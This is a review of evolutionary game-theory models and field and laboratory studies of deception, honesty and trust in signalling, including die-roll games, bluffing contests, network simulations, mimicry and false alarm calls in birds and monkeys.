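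According to Huttegger and colleagues, a small rate of mutation turns these loops into inward spirals, as in the coin-toss game, so the population settles close to the hybrid equilibrium.

Demographic noise without mutation should have the opposite effect. By analogy with the coin-toss game, a finite population that copies by pairwise comparison would drift outward and lose a strategy after a time proportional to its size. If bluffing disappears first, trusting receivers take over and the population becomes completely honest, although a single new bluffer could undo this. If trusting receivers disappear first, donations stop.

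Harrington and colleagues simulated finite populations of 100 and 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 percent. They used tournament selection, in which the member of a small random group with the highest payoff reproduces. The results for honest signaling were close to those for infinite populations as long as the groups had more than two members. The results for hybrid equilibria differed more, and senders who signaled only when healthy sometimes invaded, which hardly ever happened in the infinite model.

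The selection rule is a more likely cause than population size. With 100 or 1,000 players per role, a mutation rate of 1 percent produces one to ten mutants per role in each generation, about enough to hold the coin-toss game near its centre. In a tournament, the player with the higher payoff wins, however small the lead. Selection therefore does not weaken as the payoffs become equal, and the population overshoots the mixed equilibrium. Harrington and colleagues cite earlier proofs that tournament selection cannot settle on such an equilibrium. Their simulations give reason for caution about tournament selection, but little evidence about finite populations that use gentler copying rules.

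### Honest signaling without an equilibrium

Small populations can communicate well even when honesty is not an equilibrium and signals don't directly affect payoffs. Huttegger and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the state is high 40 percent of the time and low otherwise. The receiver wants to match its act to the state, but the sender always prefers the high act. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

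| | High act | Low act |
|---|---|---|
| High state | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low state | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

In equilibrium, signals carry no information and the receiver always chooses the low act. But the rare-mutation method predicts that a small population under the Moran process, with strong selection and everyone playing both roles, spends 57 percent of its time signaling perfectly and only 19 percent in equilibrium.

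The sizes of the payoff differences explain this. Without communication, senders average 0.48 and receivers 0.6. With perfect signaling, they average 0.88 and 1. A sender who then lies about the low state gets 1, a gain of 0.12. Moving into honest signaling therefore brings a much larger gain than moving out of it. In a small population, chance often eliminates a mutant with a small advantage, so the population stays honest for a long time. As the population grows, small advantages matter more, and the time spent signaling falls.

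Veller and Hayward found a similar effect in the beer-quiche game, in which the receiver wants to fight only weak senders. With fewer than about 20 players per role, breakfast revealed the sender's type in the most common state: weak senders ate quiche, strong ones drank beer, and receivers fought the quiche-eaters. This is not an equilibrium, because a weak sender could avoid the fight by drinking beer. But only one sender in ten is weak, so switching to beer raises a sender's average payoff only from 2.8 to 2.9. With more than about 20 players per role, the all-beer equilibrium was the most common state.

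These results are consistent with the finding that honesty is rarer in finite populations, because small populations follow the incentives less closely. They stray from honesty more often when it is an equilibrium, but may also adopt it when it is not.

### Degrees of misalignment

Veller and Hayward studied how much the players' interests can differ before communication fails, using a simplified version of a game that economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The state is 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. The sender picks one of three signals, and the receiver then picks a number from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The receiver wants the number to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the misalignment. Each player's payoff is minus the squared distance from the number it wants, whichever signal is sent.

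If the misalignment is 0.3 and the state is 0, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.3. The receiver chooses 0 after an honest signal and 1 after the signal for state 1. Since 0 is closer to 0.3, the sender is honest. Once the misalignment exceeds 0.5, the sender prefers to exaggerate, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

A coarser code can keep the sender honest at levels of misalignment where it would exaggerate under a more precise code. The sender uses one signal for state 0 and another for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds to the second signal with 1.5. Exaggerating in state 0 therefore raises the response to 1.5, which benefits the sender only if the misalignment exceeds 0.75.

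With 100 players per role, strong selection and rare mutation, the populations behaved much as the incentives suggest.

| Misalignment | Most common type of signaling |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Fully informative |
| 0.4 to 1 | Partly informative, mostly the code that separates 0 from the rest |
| Above 1 | Uninformative |

Full honesty stopped being the most common outcome at a misalignment of 0.4, although it remains an equilibrium up to 0.5. Partly informative signaling was still the most common up to 1, beyond the 0.75 at which it stops being an equilibrium. For the most part, though, the populations used the most informative code that the misalignment allowed. Crawford and Sobel had expected this because such a code is better for both sides and stands out as a natural choice, but Veller and Hayward's players reach it without reasoning this way.

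Veller and Hayward did not vary population size in this game, but its effect should depend on the misalignment. Below 0.5, full honesty is an equilibrium and any deviation from it lowers the deviator's payoff, so larger populations should leave it less often. Above 0.75, some sender can gain by deviating from any partly informative code, so larger populations should communicate less, as they do in the beer-quiche game.

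### Four kinds of lies

Lies also differ in who gains from them. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulates the die-roll game of Erat and Gneezy. Both players get nothing if the receiver guesses right. If the guess is wrong, each gains or loses an amount between 0 and 1. This gives four kinds of lies, depending on whether the sender gains or loses and whether the receiver does.

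The simulations used a single population of 500 to 1,000 players. A coin toss decided which player was the sender in each meeting. Two randomly chosen players each played four others, and one then copied the other with a probability that rose with the payoff difference. Capraro and colleagues started with random strategies, ran the process for 10,000 to a million rounds of updating, and averaged the results of up to 2,000 runs.

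| Kind of lie | Sender, if the guess is wrong | Receiver, if the guess is wrong | Final share of liars | Final share of believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Loses | Loses | None | All |
| Black | Gains | Loses | Most | Few |
| Altruistic white | Loses | Gains | Most | Few |
| Pareto white | Gains | Gains | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

When lies are spiteful, the players' interests fully align, because both want a correct guess. Honesty then works better than lies that receivers disbelieve, because a receiver who disbelieves a lie about a die still guesses wrong four times in five. Pawlowitsch's condition holds here too. If a wrong guess lowers the two players' payoffs by an average of L, then a is 0, b is −L and d is −0.8L, and −L is greater than −1.6L. If honest believers and lying disbelievers are the only two strategies, honest believers need only slightly more than a sixth of a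 large population to win. A random start gives them about a quarter, which helps explain why they always prevailed.

With Pareto white lies, both players gain from a wrong guess, and they can always produce one either by lying to believers or by telling the truth to disbelievers. Truth-telling disbelievers prevailed when receivers had more to gain, and lying believers prevailed when senders did. This is because when the two types meet, the guess is wrong only if the lying believer sends, and then only four times in five. When it is wrong, the lying believer gets the sender's gain and the truth-telling disbeliever gets the receiver's. The share of liars is therefore a poor guide to how well the players cooperate, since both arrangements serve everyone equally well once the whole population has adopted one.

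Black lies and altruistic white lies involve a conflict, but the simulations did not settle at the mixed equilibrium of the die game. When a wrong guess cost the receiver 0.5, the share of lying disbelievers rose from about 90 percent to almost 100 percent as the sender's gain increased. Nearly all the others were truth-telling disbelievers. Oddly, though, lying believers took over almost completely when the sender's gain was only about 0.01.

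Capraro and colleagues treat these shares as steady states. But their model has no mutation, so many of the shares are probably averages over populations that had become uniform. A final share of 40 percent liars could mean that everyone lied in 40 percent of the runs. This would explain why lying disbelievers are so common under black lies. Truth-telling and belief each have a share of only one-sixth at equilibrium, so chance can eliminate them more easily than lying and disbelief. In some cases, populations above about 10,000 oscillated before settling, which fits this explanation. With mutation, a population of lying disbelievers would not last under black lies, just as in the coin-toss game.

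### Bluffing in contests

Rivals who fight over a resource share little beyond an interest in avoiding injury. In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that this interest can keep signals honest even when they take no effort to produce. In his model, two animals are each weak or strong and show one of two signals. Each then flees, attacks, or attacks only if the other stays. An honest weak animal signals that it is weak and gives way to a strong one. A weak animal that bluffs can scare off other weak animals, but it risks an attack by a strong one. If that attack does enough harm, bluffing does not spread.

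Számadó showed in 2000 that bluffers and honest signalers can also coexist, because bluffing benefits bluffers less as it becomes more common. Simulations by Szalai and Számadó in 2009 produced many such mixtures, but those of Helgesen and colleagues in 2013 produced none. Számadó's *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017) investigated why by varying four assumptions that differed between the two studies.

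| Assumption | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies that can evolve | 8 | All possible ones | Small |
| Payoffs, mainly for animals that flee | More favorable to bluffing | Less favorable | Moderate |
| Strategies present at the start | 8 | Random mixture of all | Large |
| Costs and value of the resource | About 10,000 combinations | 12 combinations | Large |

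Számadó allowed all strategies to evolve in every run. These reduce to 36 distinct kinds of behavior because each animal stays weak or strong for life. He tested 3,000 combinations of costs and resource values from the 2009 study, with ten runs each, as well as those of Helgesen and colleagues. Bluffing became much rarer only when he adopted at least three of the later study's assumptions, and it almost vanished only with all four. The same changes also reduced honest signaling. Populations that started with a random mixture of strategies usually ended up using no signals at all.

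A random start makes it hard for signaling to evolve because a signal is useful only if others respond to it sensibly. Számadó argues that a random start is also unrealistic, because real signals probably developed from cues that were already informative, such as the opening movements of an attack. A few well-matched strategies are therefore a more plausible starting point. The same consideration applies to the Sir Philip Sidney game, where populations that started out silent rarely became honest.

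His results show that mixtures of bluffing and honesty can evolve, but not how common they should be. He took the 3,000 combinations from regions where signaling had already evolved in the 2009 study, which made success more likely. Populations without signaling dominated in the range that Helgesen and colleagues used, regardless of the payoffs and starting strategies. Whether bluffers and honest signalers coexist in a particular species therefore depends on how much its members lose by fighting relative to what the winner gains.

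## Does it matter who meets and copies whom?

In a well-mixed population, any sender may meet any receiver, and anyone may copy anyone else in the same role. But most people and animals deal mainly with a few others. Modelers represent this with a network, whose links determine who can meet or copy whom.

In a small neighborhood, the mix of strategies is more likely to differ greatly from the population's by chance. Suppose half of all receivers believe what they are told, so that lying and truth-telling have the same average payoff. A sender linked to four randomly placed receivers has a 31 percent chance that at least three of them are believers, and the same chance that at least three are disbelievers. Because the links are fixed, such an imbalance lasts until the receivers change strategy.

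Copying between neighbors also produces clusters of players with the same strategy. Clusters help strategies that do well against themselves, such as cooperation, because players in the middle meet only each other. Liars in the coin-toss game never meet other liars, so clustering doesn't help them in this way. But truth-telling may die out in one district while it is spreading in another, and later spread back.

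Players with more neighbors are copied more often. If each player compares itself with one random neighbor each round, and most players have four neighbors, then a player with four neighbors is observed about once per round and a player with 100 is observed about 25 times.

A modeler can separate the effects of structure from those of finite size by enlarging the population while keeping neighborhoods small. Chance then takes longer to eliminate a strategy from the whole population, but the effects of structure remain.

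### Three networks for two roles

The coin-toss game needs three networks. One links senders to the receivers they meet, another links senders who can copy each other, and the third links receivers who can copy each other. These networks need not overlap. For example, a seller may copy a sales pitch from a rival in another town and never meet that rival's customers.

Suppose 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers live in 100 villages, with ten of each per village. If they meet and copy others only within their village, each village becomes uniform after about ten generations, whereas a well-mixed population of this size would take about a thousand. With equal stakes and an even start, about a quarter of the villages end up in each of the four absorbing states.

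Senders might also copy senders in other villages. In a village of liars and disbelievers, the senders always lose and would do better to tell the truth. The winning senders they see elsewhere are either truth tellers among disbelievers or liars among believers. Copying a truth teller brings back the strategy their village had lost, while copying a liar changes nothing. Links between villages therefore act much like mutation until the whole population has lost a strategy. Under Vieira and Fontanari's copying rule, these links help only the losing role, because winners never copy anyone.

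No one appears to have studied the coin-toss game on three such networks. The network models below use a single population in which players either take both roles or have no separate roles, so they can't show whether the slower role would still win.

### Which lies spread on a network?

In *Lying on networks*, Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020) repeated their well-mixed simulations of the die-roll game with players who had fixed neighbors. They placed 500 players on a ring, linked each one to its four nearest neighbors, and then added each missing link with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.00025 adds about 31 links to the original 1,000, and a probability of 0.001 adds about 124. These shortcuts create a small-world network, in which a player's neighbors are often linked to each other but any two players are only a few steps apart. At a probability of 1, everyone is linked to everyone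 else.

The copying rule was the same as before, but players now met only their neighbors in a network. In every run, the whole population ended up with one combined strategy, such as lying and believing. A strategy's average share across runs is therefore its fixation probability, the chance that it takes over the population. This supports reading the earlier well-mixed results the same way. Populations become uniform because they are finite and have no mutation, but the network changes how likely each strategy is to take over.

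The next table gives approximate results for one set of payoffs per kind of lie. For every kind except spiteful lies, Capraro and colleagues chose payoffs for which the network made a clear difference.

| Kind of lie | Payoffs if the guess is wrong (sender, receiver) | Honest senders, well-mixed | Honest senders, ring | Honest senders, small world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2, −1 | Under 5% | 10% | 10 to 20% |
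| Altruistic white | −1, 0.3 | Under 3% | 20% | 28% |
| Pareto white | 0.6, 0.4 | 20% | Almost none | 0 to 2% |
| Spiteful | −0.5, −0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On small-world networks, black and altruistic lies became rarer only when one player's loss from a wrong guess exceeded the other's gain. A likely reason is that everyone plays both roles. When two truth-telling believers meet, they get nothing, while two lying believers each get the sender's payoff half the time and the receiver's the other half. If the two payoffs sum to less than zero, a group of honest believers does better than a group of lying ones. Fixed neighbors make honest groups more likely to stay together. In the coin-toss game with fixed roles, liars never suffer from other liars, so honest groups lose this advantage.

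This explanation is incomplete, because trust rose much more than honesty did. With the black lies in the table, believers took over about 15 percent of the well-mixed populations and about half of the networks, but most of these believers were also liars. The network therefore made little difference to receivers, who would guess wrong about 84 percent of the time in the well-mixed case and about 80 percent on a network where a tenth of the runs ended in honesty.

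With altruistic lies, truth-telling believers took over about 8 percent of runs on the ring and 20 percent on the small worlds. This difference is also puzzling, because the 31 shortcuts in the small worlds give extra neighbors to only about 60 of the 500 players and, as Capraro and colleagues describe the procedure, players copy others from anywhere in the population. The difference would be easier to understand if players copied their neighbors instead.

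### When one lie reaches a whole group

In *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021), players copied their neighbors and each sender addressed a whole group. A receiver's payoff depended partly on how many others in the group were deceived. During a pandemic, for example, someone who sees through a false claim may still suffer if others believe it and spread the disease.

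In a well-mixed population of 500, honesty and belief took over when lying lowered the sender's payoff and receivers gained a lot from being right while others were wrong. From a random start, a believer is deceived half the time and a disbeliever 90 percent of the time, so belief has an early advantage. When lying benefited the sender, lying believers spread at first but then mostly gave way to truth-telling disbelievers.

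Kumar and colleagues then arranged the players in overlapping groups around a ring. Truth-telling believers now evolved even with a small reward for being right while others were wrong, and did so more easily in small groups than in large ones. Four networks built from real-world data gave similar results. This effect comes from the network's structure, since it depends on groups being small compared with the network.

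### Deceivers who pass as contributors

Players can also respond to deception by investigating each other. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues studied this in *The evolution of deception* (2021), using a well-mixed population of 100 and treating shared knowledge as a public good. In each game, contributors put 1 into a pool, the model triples the total, and all participants share it equally. Defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers also contribute nothing but pretend to contribute, so ordinary punishers miss them. Interrogators give up some of their payoff to find and punish deceivers but ignore open defectors. Players can also stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff.

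Pool punishers contribute in advance to a shared system of punishment, while peer punishers lose some payoff for each defector they punish. Sarkadi and colleagues compared six combinations, always starting with only defectors and averaging over 1,000 simulations. The table gives the results when players always copied a better strategy.

| Available responses | Deceivers possible? | Cooperative players | Free-riders |
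|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and peer punishers | No | Over 99% | Almost none |
| Pool and peer punishers | Yes | 20% | 62% |
| Pool punishers, separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 59% |
| Peer punishers, separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Interrogators who are also pool punishers | Yes | 13% | 60% |
| Interrogators who are also peer punishers | Yes | 77% | 16% |

Cooperation recovered only when the same players both interrogated suspects and punished defectors one by one. Players who only interrogate leave defectors unpunished, and players who only punish defectors leave deceivers unpunished, so both give up some of their payoff to remove only one kind of free-rider.

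The recovery was fragile. When Sarkadi and colleagues reduced imitation strength from infinity to 1,000, the last combination produced only 28 percent cooperation and 49 percent free-riding. Under the usual S-shaped copying rule, a strength of 1,000 would already make a player almost certain to copy someone who earns 0.01 more. If the model uses such a rule, its most encouraging result depends on very small payoff differences. Deception also prevailed against these interrogators when deceivers communicated skillfully enough.

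### Deceiver's Game X

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) introduced a simpler model called Deceiver's Game X. It has three strategies and no separate roles. Deceivers try to make others believe something false, truth tellers communicate honestly without checking what others say, and investigators are honest but give up some payoff to verify what they are told.

β is the benefit of deceiving a truth teller, θ is the cost of deceiving, γ is the cost of investigating, and ε is a penalty for exposed deceivers. The table gives the row player's payoff.

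| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | β − θ | (1 − ε)(γ − θ) |
| Truth teller | θ − β | 0 | γ |
| Investigator | (1 − ε)(θ − γ) | −γ | 0 |

The payoffs measure relative advantage, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A truth teller gains γ against an investigator only because the investigator loses that amount by investigating. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is evolutionarily stable only if players care about doing better than others, not just about their own payoffs.

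Whether a few players with one strategy can invade a population that uses another depends on the sign of their payoff:

- Deceivers invade truth tellers if deceiving costs less than it brings in (θ < β).
- Truth tellers invade investigators whenever investigating costs anything (γ > 0).
- Investigators invade deceivers if deceiving costs more than investigating (θ > γ) and ε is below 1.

If all three conditions hold, the strategies form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, this happens when θ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Deceivers beat both other strategies at θ = 0.1, and truth tellers do at θ = 0.6.

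Oddly, a higher exposure penalty (ε) reduces deceivers' losses to investigators within the cycle. At θ = 0.4, a deceiver loses 0.15 to an investigator if ε is 0, but only 0.03 if ε is 0.8. The penalty hurts deceivers only when θ is below γ, where it reduces what they gain from investigators.

Without the penalty, all three strategies earn the same when the population has 50 percent deceivers, 30 percent truth tellers and 20 percent investigators. With ε at 0.8, these shares become 66, 8 and 26 percent. In the simulations by Song and colleagues, a higher penalty likewise moved the cycle away from truth-telling. Their finding that penalties don't stabilize honesty is therefore weak evidence about penalties that would make exposure worse for deceivers.

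### Adding players who never change

Song and colleagues ran this game on networks of 900 players and made some of them permanent truth tellers or investigators. These committed agents represent AI systems with a set policy. The others, called adaptive players, copied those they were linked to and mutated at a rate of one in 100,000. The study used three networks: a square lattice where everyone had four neighbors, a scale-free network with an average of about four links per player but a few hubs with many more, and a network where everyone was linked to everyone else.

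With θ = 0.4 and no exposure penalty, committed truth tellers increased deception among adaptive players over a wide range. Committed investigators reduced deception and increased truth-telling. The next table gives the strongest responses, averaged over 20 runs.

| Network | Committed truth tellers | Highest share of adaptive deceivers | Committed investigators | Highest share of adaptive truth tellers |
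|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Song and colleagues explain that committed truth tellers give deceivers a lasting supply of victims, while investigators lower deceivers' payoffs. In a large, fully connected population with θ = 0.4, the payoff matrix implies that deceivers do better than investigators whenever truth tellers make up more than 30 percent of players. If committed truth tellers alone exceed that share, adaptive investigators die out, and the remaining adaptive players do best to deceive.

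Truth tellers do better than deceivers when investigators make up more than 1 − θ/β of the population, which is 20 percent here. If committed investigators exceed that share, all adaptive players should become truthful. If deceiving reduced a player's payoff by less, with θ at 0.1, more than 80 percent of the population would have to investigate.

In the fully connected population, the responses peaked at exactly these thresholds of 30 and 20 percent. Song and colleagues conclude that adding agents beyond the peak can weaken the response, but there may be a simpler reading of their numbers. When 30 percent of players are committed, 70 percent remain adaptive, and when 20 percent are committed, 80 percent do. The peaks of 70.0 and 80.0 percent therefore match a population in which every adaptive player deceives or tells the truth.

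Song and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the adaptive players, but these two fit better as shares of the whole population. If so, the decline beyond the peak in that network only means that fewer adaptive players are left, and adding more investigators does no harm. The same may be true of the lattice, where the peaks are close to the highest possible shares of 87 and 71 percent. This explanation can't fully account for the scale-free network, where the response fell after its first peak and rose again when about 30 percent of players were committed.

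Very small committed groups may work partly by preventing a strategy from disappearing. At the mutation rate used, a mutation occurs only about once every 110 rounds in the whole population. If deceivers have taken over and no investigators are left, investigators can return only through mutation, whereas a few committed investigators could start spreading at once. Committed truth tellers can instead shorten the periods when investigators dominate, which removes the deceivers' main opponents. These effects would depend on the population being finite, and more frequent mutation should weaken them.

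The cycle occurred on all three networks, so it comes from the payoffs and doesn't require network structure. When Song and colleagues removed mutation on the lattice, the cycle eventually ended with one strategy remaining, as expected in a finite population.

Differences between the networks are harder to attribute to structure alone, because players add up their payoffs from all their links. If one strategy earns 0.001 more per partner, a player on the lattice copies it with probability 51 percent. In the fully connected population, the same advantage adds up over 899 partners and makes copying almost certain. Some of the differences may therefore reflect stronger selection where players have more links. Dividing payoffs by the number of links would help separate this effect from that of structure.

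### Choosing partners

Players may also change their links. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), players with a common interest learn both how to communicate and whom to approach. They become more likely to choose the partners and strategies that have brought them higher payoffs.

Partner choice allows a kind of communication that would work badly in a well-mixed population. Suppose there are two states and two opposite codes, and some players send in code 1 but interpret signals by code 2, while others do the reverse. A message is then understood exactly when the sender and receiver are of different types. If the population is well-mixed and evenly divided, half of all messages fail. When players can choose partners, they learn to pair with the other type, and the resulting groups are stable.

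If code 1 is the true report and code 2 is its opposite, the first type are truth-telling disbelievers and the second are lying believers. Every receiver learns the true state, because each lie reaches a disbeliever and each true report reaches a believer.

Players in this model drop partners who mislead them, but nobody gains by misleading, so the failures are misunderstandings rather than deception. Partner choice would be less stable in the coin-toss game. A receiver would look for senders whose reports it reads correctly, but those senders would lose every round and look for other receivers. A link could last only if the losing player had no better alternative.

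### Lying about past moves

Players can also lie about their own past behavior. In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, Hartvigsen (2026) placed 1,600 players on a square lattice whose opposite edges join up. Two cooperators score 3 each, two defectors score 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In the main version, players use tit-for-tat, doing what the opponent did last, but they rely on the opponent's own report of that move, which is true only with a certain probability.

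Each player plays eight times per round, twice with each of four opponents. One of its four neighbors then replaces it, and higher-scoring neighbors are more likely to do so. The probability of telling the truth can mutate in steps of 0.05, but cooperators and defectors don't mutate into each other.

Populations that began with an even mix of cooperators and defectors became truthful cooperators if the initial probability of telling the truth was at least 0.75, and lying defectors if it was below 0.7. Hartvigsen links the threshold to being truthful with most of one's neighbors, which at 0.75 means three out of four.

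Both outcomes are stable. Truthful cooperators score 24 per round, while defectors who always defect score 8. Lying defectors score 20, because a defector who claims to have cooperated gets cooperation in return. Lying therefore benefits a population of defectors as a whole, though less than truthful cooperation would.

The threshold depends little on the lattice. Of the five factors that Hartvigsen tested, whether opponents were nearest neighbors or came from anywhere on the lattice mattered least. Finite size probably doesn't cause the threshold either, since selection favors honesty on one side of it and lying on the other. Finite size matters more for the final uniformity, because once the last cooperator or defector disappears, no mutation can bring that type back.

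## What do observations of animals and people show?

The models predict that a deceptive signal works less well as it becomes common, and that lying and distrust therefore rise and fall in cycles. They also predict that chance eventually leaves only one strategy in each role and that, without mutation, the role that changes more slowly usually wins. Studies of animals give some support to the first prediction, but hardly any research directly addresses the others.

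### Do mimics lose protection as they become common?

A 2026 review, *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, explains that mimicry should become less effective as mimics become more common relative to the dangerous species they resemble. Mimics can then coexist with non-mimics of their own species if the two forms reach equal fitness before the mimics take over.

Counts of wild butterflies fit this idea. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports 1,405 butterflies from species with genuine warning colors and only 61 from species that mimicked them, or about 23 to one. But mimics may be rare for other reasons, such as a shortage of food plants, so these counts can't show that predators keep mimics rare.

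In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022) surveyed turtle-headed sea snakes in the bays of Nouméa, New Caledonia, every year for 18 years and caught 1,427 of them. The species is practically harmless. About 80 percent of the snakes there are black, and the rest have bands like those of highly venomous snakes in the same water. When one color was unusually common, its share usually fell by the following year, and none of the colors became more or less common over the whole period.

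Chance alone can produce this pattern. The surveys caught about 54 percent of the resident snakes, so the share of banded snakes in the catch can vary even when the population doesn't change. If 10 percent of the population is always banded, a catch that happens to contain 14 percent will usually be followed by one with a smaller share. Shine and colleagues also counted snakes instead of comparing shares, but this doesn't solve the problem. They inferred the mimicry partly from the behavior of small fish, which flee from banded snakes and attack black ones, but the snakes' likely predators are large fish and sea eagles.

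The survey also provides little evidence about fixation. These snakes take two to three years to mature, so 18 years cover at most nine generations. In a population of a few hundred, losing a color by chance would typically take hundreds of generations.

*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* points out that experiments on mimicry often kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics meant removing the dangerous animals they resembled. Predators may then have attacked more because there were fewer dangerous prey rather than because there were more mimics. In that paper's simulation, protection depended on the absolute number of dangerous prey, and adding mimics often did no harm.

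*Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023) tested whether inaccurate mimics survive better when a predator's mistakes hurt more. People played the predator and had to tell artificial prey apart. Attacking a dangerous item gave them either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration, and the results fit the hypothesis. In the coin-toss game, by contrast, wrongly trusting and wrongly distrusting are equally bad for the receiver, so higher stakes don't favor caution.

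### False alarms

Fork-tailed drongos, birds of the Kalahari Desert, follow other animals and give genuine alarms when a predator approaches. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and steal the food once the finder has fled. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports observations of 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos. A single drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of which imitate other species.

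Flower and colleagues tested whether listeners learn by playing three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 pied babblers that had been given food. When all three calls were the same, the babblers stopped feeding for a shorter time after the third than after the first. When the third call was of a different type, their reaction did not weaken.

When drongos tried again to steal from the same victim, they changed their call on 74 percent of 151 occasions. They were more likely to change it after a failure than after a success, and changing it after a failure made the next theft more likely to succeed.

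This is good evidence that repetition weakens a false alarm, and that losing senders are more likely to change, as Vieira and Fontanari's copying rule assumes. Unlike a failed liar in the coin-toss game, who can only switch to the truth, a drongo can switch to another lie. It can also go back to a call it has stopped using, so it doesn't permanently lose a strategy. The drongo's situation is therefore closer to the models with mutation, where changing quickly helps the losing side.

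Siberian jays distrust particular callers rather than particular calls. Jays sometimes give false hawk alarms in a neighboring territory to get at the food there. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded hawk alarms to breeding jays in Sweden that were feeding alone. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Caller | Time until the bird left the food | Time until it returned |
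|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 | 437 |
| Stranger, same experiment | 9.2 | 184 |
| Neighbor | 20.1 | 193 |
| Stranger, separate experiment | 15.2 | 132 |
| No alarm | 45.1 | 68 |

Only 12 birds heard former group members, but the difference is very large. Neighbors' alarms still seem to have had some effect, since the birds left sooner than they did without an alarm. However, the researchers measured the no-alarm baseline two to three years later. Ignoring neighbors is fairly safe, because the researchers observed false alarms about every five days, while a jay encounters a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months.

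False alarms by neighbors may continue because they work on some listeners. In an earlier experiment, breeders accompanied by young birds fled immediately from strangers' alarms. Cunha and Griesser suggest that the breeders do this because the young birds have to learn what the call means. In the coin-toss game, a receiver treats all senders alike, but if receivers can recognize senders, trust within a group can survive even when lying between groups is common.

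Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina ignore more alarm calls when they are competing for food, which is when false alarms benefit the caller. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) compared alarms that monkeys gave in response to model predators with false alarms given near platforms holding bananas. The calls sounded almost the same. When the researchers played them back away from any competition, listeners reacted to both about equally often, so the monkeys seem to judge alarms by the situation rather than the sound.

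During competition, the monkeys fled less often but looked around about as often as usual. Looking around takes little effort and lets a monkey check a call without leaving the food to the caller. Fleeing less often may not be a defense against deception, though, because monkeys busy competing for food might ignore any kind of signal.

Not all receivers become more skeptical. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that these monkeys also give deceptive alarms. Listeners responded more often when competition was strong, and the researchers found no direct evidence of a defense against deception.

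### Bluffing in front of several listeners

Members of the same species also bluff one another. Male green frogs with deep croaks are usually large, but some small males lower their voices and scare off rivals that would beat them in a fight. Mantis shrimps may threaten intruders even when they are too weak to fight. According to a University of Rochester press release, the biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of their confrontations and found that weaker animals can deceive stronger ones.

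Opponents may keep believing such threats because testing them is dangerous. If an injury harms an intruder four times as much as gaining a burrow helps it, attacking an owner that threatens benefits the intruder on average only when more than 80 percent of threats are bluffs. If one owner in ten is weak, all the weak owners can bluff and intruders still do better by withdrawing. There is no cycle because neither side gains by changing its behavior. The coin-toss game can't produce this outcome because it has no strong owners, whose honest threats make it worthwhile for intruders to believe the bluffs too.

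Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, proposed a further reason why dishonesty and belief can coexist. In their model, several types of listeners with different payoffs hear the same signal. Signalers and listeners adjust their behavior to its current payoff, through either learning or evolution. They can reach a stable outcome in which signalers are sometimes dishonest and listeners still believe them.

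A newspaper article about the model (Zimmer, 2006) illustrates it with frogs. A male's mating call attracts females, but also sneaky males that try to intercept them. The caller usually courts whoever approaches, but sometimes he attacks instead. This drives sneaky males away, at the risk of attacking a potential mate. If a female gains 10 from courtship and loses 5 from an attack, she does better to approach as long as fewer than two-thirds of her approaches end in an attack. The caller doesn't want to keep females away, and he can deter the sneaky males without attacking that often.

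A sender facing only opponents has no such reason for restraint. The explanation therefore depends on some listeners sharing the sender's interests, and it doesn't explain lasting deception in a pure conflict. Reeve said the model still needed detailed experimental tests. One possible test follows from Zimmer's suggestion that solitary animals may evolve to be more honest than animals in large societies.

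### Opposed interests in the laboratory

Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz designed an experiment that closely resembles the coin-toss game. The sender learns which of two payoff tables applies and sends a true or false message about it. The receiver then chooses an action. If the action matches the table, the receiver gets 100 points and the sender gets 40. Otherwise, the sender gets 100 and the receiver gets 40. Since the stakes are equal, standard theory predicts that half the senders lie and half the receivers trust the message.

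Vorsatz, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2021), in *Masculinity and Lying*, ran this experiment with 168 men in Madrid, who each made one choice in each role. As senders, 37.5 percent lied, and as receivers, 63.1 percent trusted the message. Against these receivers, a liar would win 63 percent of the time and a truth teller 37 percent. If people copy successful players, both lying and trust should increase from these levels, but the experiment couldn't test this because the participants got no feedback.

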